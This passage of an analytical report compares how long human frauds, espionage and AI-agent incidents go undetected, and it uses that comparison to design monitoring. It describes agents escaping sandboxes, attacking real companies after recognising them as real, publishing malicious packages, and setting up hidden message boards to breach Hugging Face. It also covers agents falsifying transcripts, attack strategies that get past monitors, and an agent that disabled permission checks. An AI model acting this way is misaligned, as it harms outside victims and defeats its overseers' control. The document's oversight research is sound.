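From the first row to the last, the median loss and the assumed duration both increase about 28-fold, so β is about 1. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all eight rows also gives about 1, or 0.9 if the rows are weighted by their share of cases. The estimate depends somewhat on the durations assumed for the shortest and longest ranges. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a β of 0.8 if those durations are two months and ten years, and 1.15 if they are four months and six years.

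However, the loss per month falls over roughly the first two years, then rises until about the fifth. That could be because fraudsters become bolder after two years without being caught, or because different people commit the longer frauds.

ACFE's figures by rank support the second explanation. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and cost $6,300 a month, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $20,700 a month. Because executives steal more per month and take longer to catch, losses seem to grow faster with time than they do in any single fraud. In the extreme case where ordinary employees committed all the shortest frauds and executives all the longest, rank would explain about a threefold increase in loss, and β would fall to about 0.6.

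Some types of fraud may last because they lose money slowly. False expense claims went unnoticed for a median of 18 months, 50% longer than the typical fraud, but cost only $1,900 a month. This fits the earlier argument that small errors can go undetected for a long time without doing much harm.

### What medians of detected frauds leave out

The median loss in each duration range describes the middle case, but most of the money is in the largest cases. If every fraud cost the median for its duration, the average loss would be about $199,000, and the longest 5% of frauds would cause 28% of all losses. ACFE reports an average of $1,457,000, about seven times as much. The longest frauds' real share of losses could be much higher or lower than 28%, depending on how long the multimillion-dollar frauds lasted.

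The table also compares different frauds instead of following the same ones over time, and it includes only frauds that someone detected. This could bias the estimate of β in either direction. If employers tend to notice a fraud once its losses reach a certain size, the frauds that last for years will be those whose losses grow slowly, and the estimate will be too low. If employers never find the small, slow frauds, or don't think them worth investigating, the long cases in the data will be unusually expensive, and the estimate will be too high.

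### How much of the loss time explains

In ACFE's data, a quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more. A lognormal distribution with those quartiles has a σ of about 2.45. It predicts that 18% of frauds would cost at least $1 million, and the actual share was 20%.

Durations vary much less. A lognormal with a median of 12 months and 5% of cases above five years has a σ of about 1. If c doesn't depend on duration, the variances add:

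Var(ln H) = β² Var(ln T) + Var(ln c)

With β = 1, the total on the left is about 6, of which duration contributes about 1. Time undetected would then explain only about a sixth of the variation in the logarithm of losses, and differences in how much the culprits could take per month would explain the rest.

The longest frauds are therefore a rather different group from the most expensive ones. Under these assumptions, the most expensive 5% of frauds cause about 79% of all losses, while the longest 5% cause about 26%. Long frauds cost more on average, but eliminating the longest 5% would still leave an employer with about three quarters of its expected losses.

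Fraud losses can differ for reasons unrelated to duration, such as the number of people involved. Frauds with one, two, and three or more culprits all lasted a median of 12 months, but their median losses were $55,000, $125,000 and $324,000 respectively. People who work together can get around checks that depend on one employee watching another, and they can apparently take far more in the same time. Cooperating copies of an AI agent might do the same.

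Better monitoring seems to shorten frauds, but the evidence is weak. In ACFE's comparison, frauds that employers caught through surveillance lasted a median of six months, compared with seven for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and 24 for those the police told them about. Automated checks may simply catch the kinds of fraud that are easiest to catch, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

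### Insider fraud at American financial firms

A smaller study with more detail on each case found a much weaker link between time and loss. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), written for Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders. Most of the victims were banks and other financial firms. The cases came from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crime, and all but one of the insider cases ended in a conviction.

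In the 47 insider cases with known dates, the fraud went undetected for an average of almost 32 months. Frauds shorter than 32 months cost an average of about $382,750, and longer ones cost about $479,000, only 25% more. If the longer frauds lasted three times as long on average, β would be about 0.2. Cummings and colleagues report no definitive correlation between duration and loss.

The averages also can't include the most expensive case in the study, a fraud that cost $28 million. Even spread over half of all 80 cases, that loss alone would bring their average to $700,000. Including this one case could reverse the comparison or multiply the gap, which is a good reason not to put much weight on either average.

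In individual cases, the damage can be only loosely related to how long the crime goes undetected. One accountant invented an employee at a client company and collected the salary, along with some fraudulent cheques, for six years. She took a little over $100,000, and her supervisor noticed the missing money only while preparing to buy a house. A bank branch manager gave an identity thief the account details of 25 customers over three months. The thief's team withdrew $228,000 before customers complained and investigators traced the leak through the bank's access logs.

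Culprits in the longer crimes, which Cummings and colleagues call "low and slow", took less per month and so probably attracted less attention. Customer service staff took about $18,350 a month, and their frauds lasted ten months on average. Accountants took about $11,600 a month, but their frauds lasted 41 months, so they took more in total. There were only 14 customer service staff and six accountants, but the pattern suggests that β might be below 1 in this sample because culprits who steal faster tend to get caught sooner.

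Comparing frauds by rank suggests the opposite, as it did in ACFE's data. Managers' frauds lasted an average of 33 months and had a median loss of about $200,000, while non-managers' frauds lasted an average of 18 months and had a median loss of about $112,000. Both figures were about 80% higher for managers, so this comparison on its own would give a β of about 1.

These cases are not typical of all insider fraud. Many employers never prosecute, because the sums are small, the case would be hard to prove or they fear bad publicity. If short frauds with small losses are the least likely to reach the Secret Service, the short cases in the study will have unusually large losses, which would make the estimate of β too low.

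### The size and cost of data breaches

The largest data breaches are also much larger than the typical one, but researchers disagree about how extreme the tail is. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette fitted a power law with a tail index of about 0.7 to the number of personal records lost per incident. An index that low would make the expected loss infinite. In 2016, Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that a lognormal distribution described breach sizes well.

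Neither result requires long dwell times. Databases vary enormously in size, and an intruder may need only one night to copy a very large one. The number of records is also an imperfect measure of harm, since a million email addresses may matter less than a thousand medical files.

IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million in its latest annual study. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, companies took an average of 183 days to detect a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 days in total.

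IBM's figures suggest that breaches cost more when they take longer to contain, but that the cost grows more slowly than the time. In the 2025 data, breaches identified and contained in less than 200 days cost $3.87 million on average (databreachcost.pages.dev, 2026), while the average for all breaches was $4.44 million. If about half took longer than 200 days, those breaches cost about $5 million on average, or 30% more than the shorter ones. If they also lasted three times as long, β would again be about 0.2.

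That estimate is even rougher than the one for fraud. Large, complicated breaches take longer to investigate, so high cost may cause some of the delay. The costs counted are also those of the breached company, and about 63% of the 2026 average came from detection, escalation and lost business. A stolen design or password may do much more harm to other people, and that harm could keep growing after the company has stopped counting its costs.

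### When three long-serving spies did their damage

The longest insider episodes are espionage cases, and their harm is the hardest to measure because nobody can put a reliable figure on a betrayed source or a stolen war plan. But official reviews show roughly when some of the worst damage happened, and the timing differs from spy to spy.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia from spring 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, he gave away information that led to the exposure and execution of at least ten CIA and FBI sources. Much of the damage came early. By June 1985 he had named the FBI's two most important sources in the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. The CIA and FBI lost nearly every significant source they had against the Soviet Union in 1985 and 1986, so catching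 Ames after three years instead of nine would have been too late for many of those sources.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, did more of his damage later. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) divides his spying into three periods: 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991, and 1999 until his arrest in February 2001. His dwell time was more than 21 years, but he actively spied for only about nine of them.

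Hanssen did less damage in his first period of spying than in the later two. In October 1985 he offered his services to the KGB, and within two months he passed on some of his most damaging information, including the names of the two sources that Ames had already betrayed. He later handed over thousands of pages of secret documents, some about American plans for nuclear war. The value of β depends on whether his career counts as one episode or three, because the damage grew slowly and then very fast when measured from 1979, but some of the worst came at the start when measured from 1985. Either way, catching him in 1981 would have prevented most of the harm.

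Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), is a clearer example of a spy whose access grew with time. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she joined the DIA the following year. She became a leading expert on Cuba and won one of the intelligence community's highest awards. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) reports that she gained access to several additional highly restricted programmes between 1999 and 2001. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the US government considered the case among its most damaging because Montes knew defence secrets and could influence policy.

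Montes kept her access even after she was detected. By late November 2000, senior defence officials knew that the FBI was investigating her, but she kept working for almost ten more months while the FBI gathered evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA's director refused to wait any longer because American bombing in Afghanistan was about to begin. The FBI would have preferred more time, hoping she would lead it to other Cuban spies, but arrested her on 21 September.

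### Leaks that took months

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden released far more documents in far less time. Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in the first months of 2010. The army detained her that May, after she confided in a hacker who reported her. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied a vast number of secret files in less than a year. He gave many of them to journalists and publicly identified himself in June 2013.

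People still disagree about how much harm these disclosures did and how much the public gained from them. But both cases show that computers have weakened the link between how long an insider is active and how much they can take, because someone who can copy files in bulk doesn't need a long career to take a lot. By contrast, Hanssen carried documents out of the office over many years, and Montes memorised secrets at work and typed them up at home.

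An agency learns that it has lost documents when a newspaper publishes them, much as a victim learns of an intrusion from a ransom note. A leaker who wants publicity therefore can't have a very long dwell time. A spy who gives the same documents to a foreign government can remain hidden, and the agency may go on relying on plans and sources that its opponent already knows about. The harm from stolen secrets can therefore depend on how long the victim remains unaware of the theft, even if the theft was quick.

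### What exposed the spies, and which warnings failed

None of the three long-serving spies came to light through routine monitoring of their work.

| | Spying | What led to the spy | Warnings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985 to 1994 | A hunt for the cause of the lost sources, and money he couldn't explain | Colleagues' suspicions; evidence against him that a 1993 report played down |
| Hanssen | 1979 to 2001, with two long breaks | Information that the FBI received in late 2000 | Unexplained cash; repeated security breaches; searches for his own name |
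| Montes | 1984 to 2001 | An investigation into an unidentified Cuban agent, and information from a senior Cuban intelligence official | A coworker's report in 1996 |

People had suspicions in all three cases, but nobody acted on them effectively. Deseret News' *CIA chief called too lenient in Ames case* (1994) reports that Ames's name often came up as a possible culprit while he was still spying. By March 1993, a joint CIA and FBI team had compelling evidence against him, but its final report listed him only as one of 40 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. The Moscow Times' *Ames Case* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee later accused the CIA of "gross negligence".

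In 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. Later, FBI computer specialists found that Hanssen had tried to install a password-cracking program on his work computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI took no action.

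The coworker who reported Montes had noticed several things that looked suspicious together, including her opposition to American policy on Cuba and a meeting she had arranged just before a crisis with Havana. A DIA security officer interviewed Montes seven months later and could not substantiate the claims. According to Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020), he filed the interview away for four years, until he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. Montes had also passed a polygraph test.

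Investigators also began by suspecting the wrong agency. The FBI spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. In the search that led to Montes, investigators again thought at first that the spy probably worked for the CIA. The Defense Department's inspector general also found that reluctance to share vital information had allowed Montes to continue spying for several years.

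Hanssen's case most closely resembles that of an AI agent whose transcripts nobody reads. He ran thousands of improper searches on the FBI's computer system, looking for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone made an allegation. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone worth investigating. Hanssen said afterwards that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great.

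Missing records also hindered the hunt for the Cuban agent. The spy's travel to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay was a key lead. Investigators asked for travel records, but the military routinely destroyed some of them after six months, and the search found nothing.

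## How long harmful actions by AI agents have gone unnoticed

In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents usually did their harm within hours or days, but in several cases the people responsible for them did not notice for months. Few of the longest delays in detection involved concealment. The evidence was in stored transcripts, and the companies found it only when something prompted them to search.

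### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for cases where a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs where this could have happened. On the first day it stopped all its cybersecurity tests because of what it had seen, and on the second it identified six runs in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

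In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, everything was a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, provided by a partner firm called Irregular, could reach the internet.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that it had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

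The second victim was a security company. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after identifying the system as real. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

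The earliest of these break-ins dated from April, so its detection lag was between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, though at first it could reach only two of the three. Neither of those two had noticed anything. Victims of ordinary intrusions often learn of them from outsiders too, but here the outsider was the company whose models had broken in. Until Anthropic contacted them, the victims had no particular reason to change the passwords that the models had taken.

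### How long the runs lasted

In September, Anthropic reported that each run had involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. That is short compared with most human intrusions, but long enough for a monitor to intervene.

In the Mythos 5 run, the model took 1,881 actions. It reached the internet at about the 30th, had decided to upload a malicious package by about the 70th, and published one at about the 1,400th. In between, it spent most of its effort looking for an email address and a phone number to register an account. If the actions were evenly spaced, it published the package between 7 and 25 hours after reaching the internet.

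The dangerous step was quick, but the preparation took most of a day and left plenty of evidence. Hourly checks would therefore have been fast enough to prevent the upload, although they might have been too slow once the package was online. This slightly weakens the case for fast monitoring, at least for this kind of attack.

### The fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

The January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for between six and eight months. The model had attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic's July search for incidents of this kind missed the transcript, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR's planned investigation of the first three incidents.

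Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

How reassuring is that? Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m incidents appear in both, the same method gives

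estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4

which would mean that Anthropic has found them all. But the two searches weren't independent. AI models did much of the reading in both, and Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the second. If both searches had the same blind spot, any incidents in it would appear in neither, and the estimate would still be four. Three or four incidents are also far too few for a precise estimate.

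The search makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records contain many more break-ins as obvious as these. Claude did not try to conceal what it had done or coordinate with other agents in any of the four. The lags were long because nobody had reviewed the transcripts closely enough, so they are little evidence of how long an agent could stay hidden if it tried.

Anthropic also tested new monitors on the incidents. The real-time monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The offline monitors missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5, but caught the others they were tried on. An offline monitor running at the time might therefore have cut some of the detection lags from months to about a day and left another unchanged.

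### The false tip to the police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a Philadelphia homicide in a single form submission at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

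Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ by a day). The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune reports that they had not known about the tip until then because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it also removed one way someone might have discovered the problem sooner, because no detective read the tip and wondered where it came from.

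Anthropic had published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the tip. The transcript may not have been included in the search, or the search may have missed it because it was designed to find something much more serious. Either way, a search that finds no more break-ins can leave milder incidents undiscovered.

The report that disclosed the tip also described more intrusive behaviour. One model exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and another used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

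### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem weeks before the worst of the harm. The company's agents were supposed to work in isolation. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note requesting the file in an internal service that supplied software to agents. The next day other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board.

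OpenAI has published a timeline of what followed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software service | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided that the test could continue |
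| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert led OpenAI to take the service offline; it resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | A third alert |
| 20 July | Lost access as OpenAI removed their accounts | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

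METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the dates for when the communication began. It dates the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July, and the start of a smaller board to about five hours earlier. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. But METR did not investigate how OpenAI detected the agents, so the dates in the right-hand column come from OpenAI alone.

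The agents' communication in May had a detection lag of about two weeks, if the internal team that saw it counts as someone responsible. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance in early July. The lag is 69 days if measured from the first note to the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

The Hugging Face break-in itself was detected much sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which was probably two to four days after it began. Its anomaly detection system raised the alarm, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in. The third alert, which started its investigation, was about the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems,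 and nobody connected these with Hugging Face until responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

Two to four days was still too slow, because the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access in several others. On the busiest day, 11 July, investigators reconstructed 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they were also able to read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

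### One long episode or several short ones

The Hugging Face incident could support either the argument for speed or the argument about long-undetected episodes, depending on when it started. If it started on 8 July, the agents did most of the outside damage within five days, but if it started on 12 May, they did little for two months and then a great deal in three days. The interpretation of Robert Hanssen's spying also depends on which start date is used.

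Some evidence supports treating the agents' activity as connected. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access.

But the activity changed a lot between May and July. Agents asking one another for missing files were not yet attacking anybody, and OpenAI took the compromised service offline in early July. Under a strict definition that required continuous harmful activity, this would probably count as at least two episodes.

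On either count, detection alone wasn't enough. OpenAI would probably have prevented the break-in if it had ended the tests after the alert on 27 June, two weeks earlier. The company says some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Measuring only the time until the first employee noticed would give OpenAI a fairly good detection lag for May and hide the seven weeks in which the problem got worse.

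METR's findings also complicate the argument that transcripts make agents easy to catch. In the incidents METR had catalogued by June, no agent had effectively tampered with the record of its actions. In July, the agents researched ways to alter their transcripts, mainly because they thought a scoring program would read them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained deliberately falsified entries. All the falsified entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

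METR saw no sign that any agent had falsified a transcript on a large scale, but it couldn't rule this out. Its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made a number of mistakes.

### Short activity and long lags

The table below compares eight cases. Anthropic has given no exact dates for its four break-ins, so their lags are ranges or upper limits.

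| Case | Active time | Detection lag | Harm | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | 10 to 34 hours | 6 to 8 months | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | 10 to 34 hours each | Under 4 months | Copied user data and deleted records | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10 to 34 hours; package online for about an hour | Under 4 months | Ran malicious code on 15 systems and entered a company's database | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
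| Anthropic's research model | 10 to 34 hours | Under 4 months | Broke into a company's web application | Search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| False police tip, 18 July | Probably minutes | 72 days | Sent a false tip, which a spam filter stopped | Later review by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents' first message board, May | About 8 weeks, over many runs | About 2 weeks | Reached the internet and later took over an internal service | An internal team saw it |
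| Hugging Face break-in, July | Under 3 days | 2 to 4 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Ran code on 41 servers and copied private code | Hugging Face's anomaly detection; an alert about other activity at OpenAI |
| Break-in at OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | About a day | Under a day | Gained access to stored secrets | Security alert |

In the January case, the lag was at least 128 times as long as the active time. The case went undetected for more than six months, as did only about 12% of the human intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data.

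Retrospective searches or reviews uncovered the first five cases, and at least three of those had lags of more than ten weeks. In the other three cases, a person or a monitoring system noticed something while agents were still active, and the first sign came within about two weeks. This difference in lag is partly a matter of definition, since an incident that someone notices early doesn't need a retrospective search. But it fits the earlier case in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot and monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. Harmful actions seem to come to light quickly when someone is watching the agent, but can otherwise go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

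This only partly supports the view that agents can't stay hidden as long as people can. No Anthropic run lasted more than about a day and a half, and once Anthropic started looking, it took two days to find three break-ins going back to April. An employer would struggle to reconstruct an employee's actions so quickly. But although good records sped up the investigation, they didn't make it start any sooner.

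### Lags that depend on the date of a search

Detection lags from retrospective searches differ from human dwell times because a spy could be discovered on any day, while an incident in an unread transcript is found only when someone searches. If OpenAI had made its announcement in October instead of July, and nothing else had prompted Anthropic to search, the lags for Anthropic's first three incidents would have been about three months longer, even though the models' actions would have been the same.

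Suppose a company searches all its transcripts from time to time and each search finds everything. If R is the interval between two searches, incidents are more likely to happen during a long interval than a short one, so the average lag is

mean lag = E[R²] / (2 × E[R])

where E means the average over intervals. With a search every 36 days, the mean lag is 18 days. If nine intervals last 10 days each and a tenth lasts 270, the average interval is still 36 days, but the mean lag is 103. One long gap between searches can therefore account for most of the undetected time, even if every search is perfect.

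The cases in the table are also not independent, so the eight lags provide less information than eight separate observations would. OpenAI's disclosure led directly to the discovery of three of Anthropic's incidents. It led indirectly to the discovery of the fourth, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing for METR's investigation. Without the disclosure, these four incidents might still be undiscovered.

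### Whether the tail is heavy

Eight cases are too few to show whether detection lags for AI agents have a heavy tail. The longest 5% of eight episodes is less than half an episode. The single longest lag, from January, accounts for somewhere between 29% and 57% of the total in the table, depending on the exact dates and using OpenAI's nine days for Hugging Face. That looks like a lot, but even with an exponential distribution, the longest of eight lags would on average account for

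(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) / 8 ≈ 34%

of the total. The data are therefore compatible with a light tail, and with a heavy one.

No lag in the table exceeds a year, but that isn't strong evidence against very long ones. Even if the eight lags were a random sample, the true share longer than a year could be as high as 31% (the upper 95% limit). Some kinds of incident are also too recent to have gone unnoticed for ten years, as some of the espionage did. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, so by August 2026 a break-in during the first one could have gone unnoticed for only about 18 months.

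The sample is also far from random. All eight cases come from tests or training. Companies often switch off safeguards in cybersecurity tests to measure what a model can do, and the tests instruct the model to attack something. METR notes that an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in could not be solved by the intended method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use.

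Detection lags in ordinary use could be shorter or longer. A customer who watches an agent work may notice a deleted file at once, and the safeguards on released models would have blocked some of these attacks. But AI companies can search their own tests far more easily than they can investigate what an agent did inside a customer's business, and subtle errors in code or research might leave no sign as clear as an unexpected web address.

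Companies also decide which incidents to disclose and when. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Verge that Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Google may have known about the incident for months before the public report in September, so the gap between May and September does not show how long it went undetected.

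The lag is also unclear in other incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes 19 actions that models took against real people and organisations during AISI's tests in July, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI reported them on 4 August, so the lag was at most five weeks, but it could have been a few hours. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that its models had broken into a real website in one of Irregular's tests, in much the same way as Claude Opus 4.7. Adding these cases to the table would not make the tail clearer.

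The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically. If companies recorded when each incident started, when it stopped and when somebody noticed it, a few years of data could rule out some distributions of dwell times. The data would still omit any agent that hid well enough never to be found.

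## How to design monitoring for the longest episodes

A developer choosing how to monitor its agents should try to minimise the total harm it expects, not the median time to detection. If N harmful episodes happen in a year and E[H] is the average harm from one of them, the quantity to minimise is

N × E[H] + cost of monitoring

The total burden of monitoring includes computing, reviewers' time and harmless work interrupted by false alarms. A change to the monitoring can greatly reduce the median dwell time while barely changing this total.

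In the earlier example, where 95% of episodes were noisy and 5% were quiet, halving the length of the noisy episodes halved the median length but cut total undetected time by only 16%. Halving the length of the quiet ones cut total undetected time by 34%. Which change prevents more harm depends on β, the exponent that links harm to duration.

| How harm grows with duration | Harm prevented by halving noisy episodes | Harm prevented by halving quiet episodes |
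|---|---|---|
| β = ½ | 22% | 7% |
| β = 1 | 16% | 34% |
| β = 2 | 1% | 74% |

The two changes are equally good when the noisy and quiet episodes do the same total harm:

95 × 10^β = 5 × 400^β, so β = ln 19 / ln 40 ≈ 0.8

β was about 1 in the fraud data, or perhaps 0.6 after allowing for rank, and seemed nearer 0.2 for the cost of data breaches. So quiet episodes should come first where harm would keep building up, as with a leak of confidential files or a flaw in safety research, but not in every case. The comparison also assumes both changes are equally hard to make, but quiet episodes are usually harder to shorten.

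### Random audits

Most monitors look for signs of trouble, so they do worst on episodes with few signs. In a random audit, every project has some chance of review each day, however normal it looks. Suppose that chance is 2%, and a reviewer who looks at a harmful project recognises the harm half the time. The hazard rate from audits alone is then

h = 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% per day

and S(t) = 0.99^t. The median is 69 days, and 1% of episodes last longer than 458 days.

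Audits are useful even with a median of 69 days, compared with Mandiant's 14, because they add to other kinds of detection and matter most where those methods rarely work. In the two-type example, an extra 1% chance of detection each day shortens the average quiet episode from 400 days to 80, and the average noisy one from 10 days to 9. Total undetected time falls by 57%, while the median falls only from 7.5 days to 6.7.

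Random sampling is also more likely to catch long episodes than short ones. If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of all the steps agents take, it has a 2% chance of reading at least one suspicious step from an episode that contains ten, and an 86% chance if the episode contains 1,000.

Audits don't have to be equally frequent everywhere. Let q be how often harmful episodes start in a given type of project, c the damage they do per day and a the daily chance of review. If audits are the only means of detection and damage grows steadily, expected harm is proportional to qc/a. For a fixed number of reviews, total harm is lowest when

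a ∝ √(qc)

A type of project that is 100 times as dangerous should therefore get only ten times as many reviews per project. Concentrating nearly all reviews on the most obvious danger leaves almost no chance of detecting the others.

In April 2026, one of Anthropic's main offline monitors read 25% of the consequential tool calls made by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

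Human audits are expensive. A developer with 10,000 long-running projects would need 200 reviews a day to reach the 2% rate. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about 13 people. AI models could do the first reading, but the audits would then find only the problems those models can detect.

### Harm that reviewers cannot recognise

The 458-day figure assumes that each review independently has a 50% chance of catching the episode. If half of all harmful episodes are instead of a kind reviewers cannot recognize, audits will never find them, and there is no finite 99th percentile.

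In the two-type example, the average quiet episode would then last 222 days instead of 80. Doubling the number of audits would reduce that only to 212 days. Adding a different detector that checks projects at the same 2% rate and recognises half of what the reviewers can't would reduce it to 133 days.

A METR staff member's test of Anthropic's offline monitoring gives some idea of how large such blind spots are. Anthropic counts five of ten attack strategies as largely unable to get past an early version of one monitor. An improved version of the same monitor raised that count to 7.5, halving the remainder, but the tester's best strategy still got past it nearly every time.

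Detectors that work differently can help with this. In another exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a model's behaviour before release, missed the problem, but the company's monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Engineers rereading old code, network security software and users complaining about strange results can also catch problems without a transcript monitor.

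Two detectors help less if they miss the same things. If each misses a fraction m of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both will miss

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each detector misses 20% of attacks (m), both miss 4% when their misses are independent, 12% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is ½, and 20% when they miss exactly the same attacks. A developer can estimate ρ by running both detectors on the same planted attacks. Without that estimate, it might pay for a second monitor that catches almost nothing the first one misses.

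### Activity outside the monitoring

Extending coverage often helps more than improving a monitor. The company in the earlier example monitored 85% of its agents' activity. Raising the catch rate on that activity from 95% to 99% would reduce the misses from 19 in every 100 to 16, while raising coverage to 95% instead would reduce them to 10.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those agents deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed because the jobs had disappeared, so a mistake with less visible results could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs,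 but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

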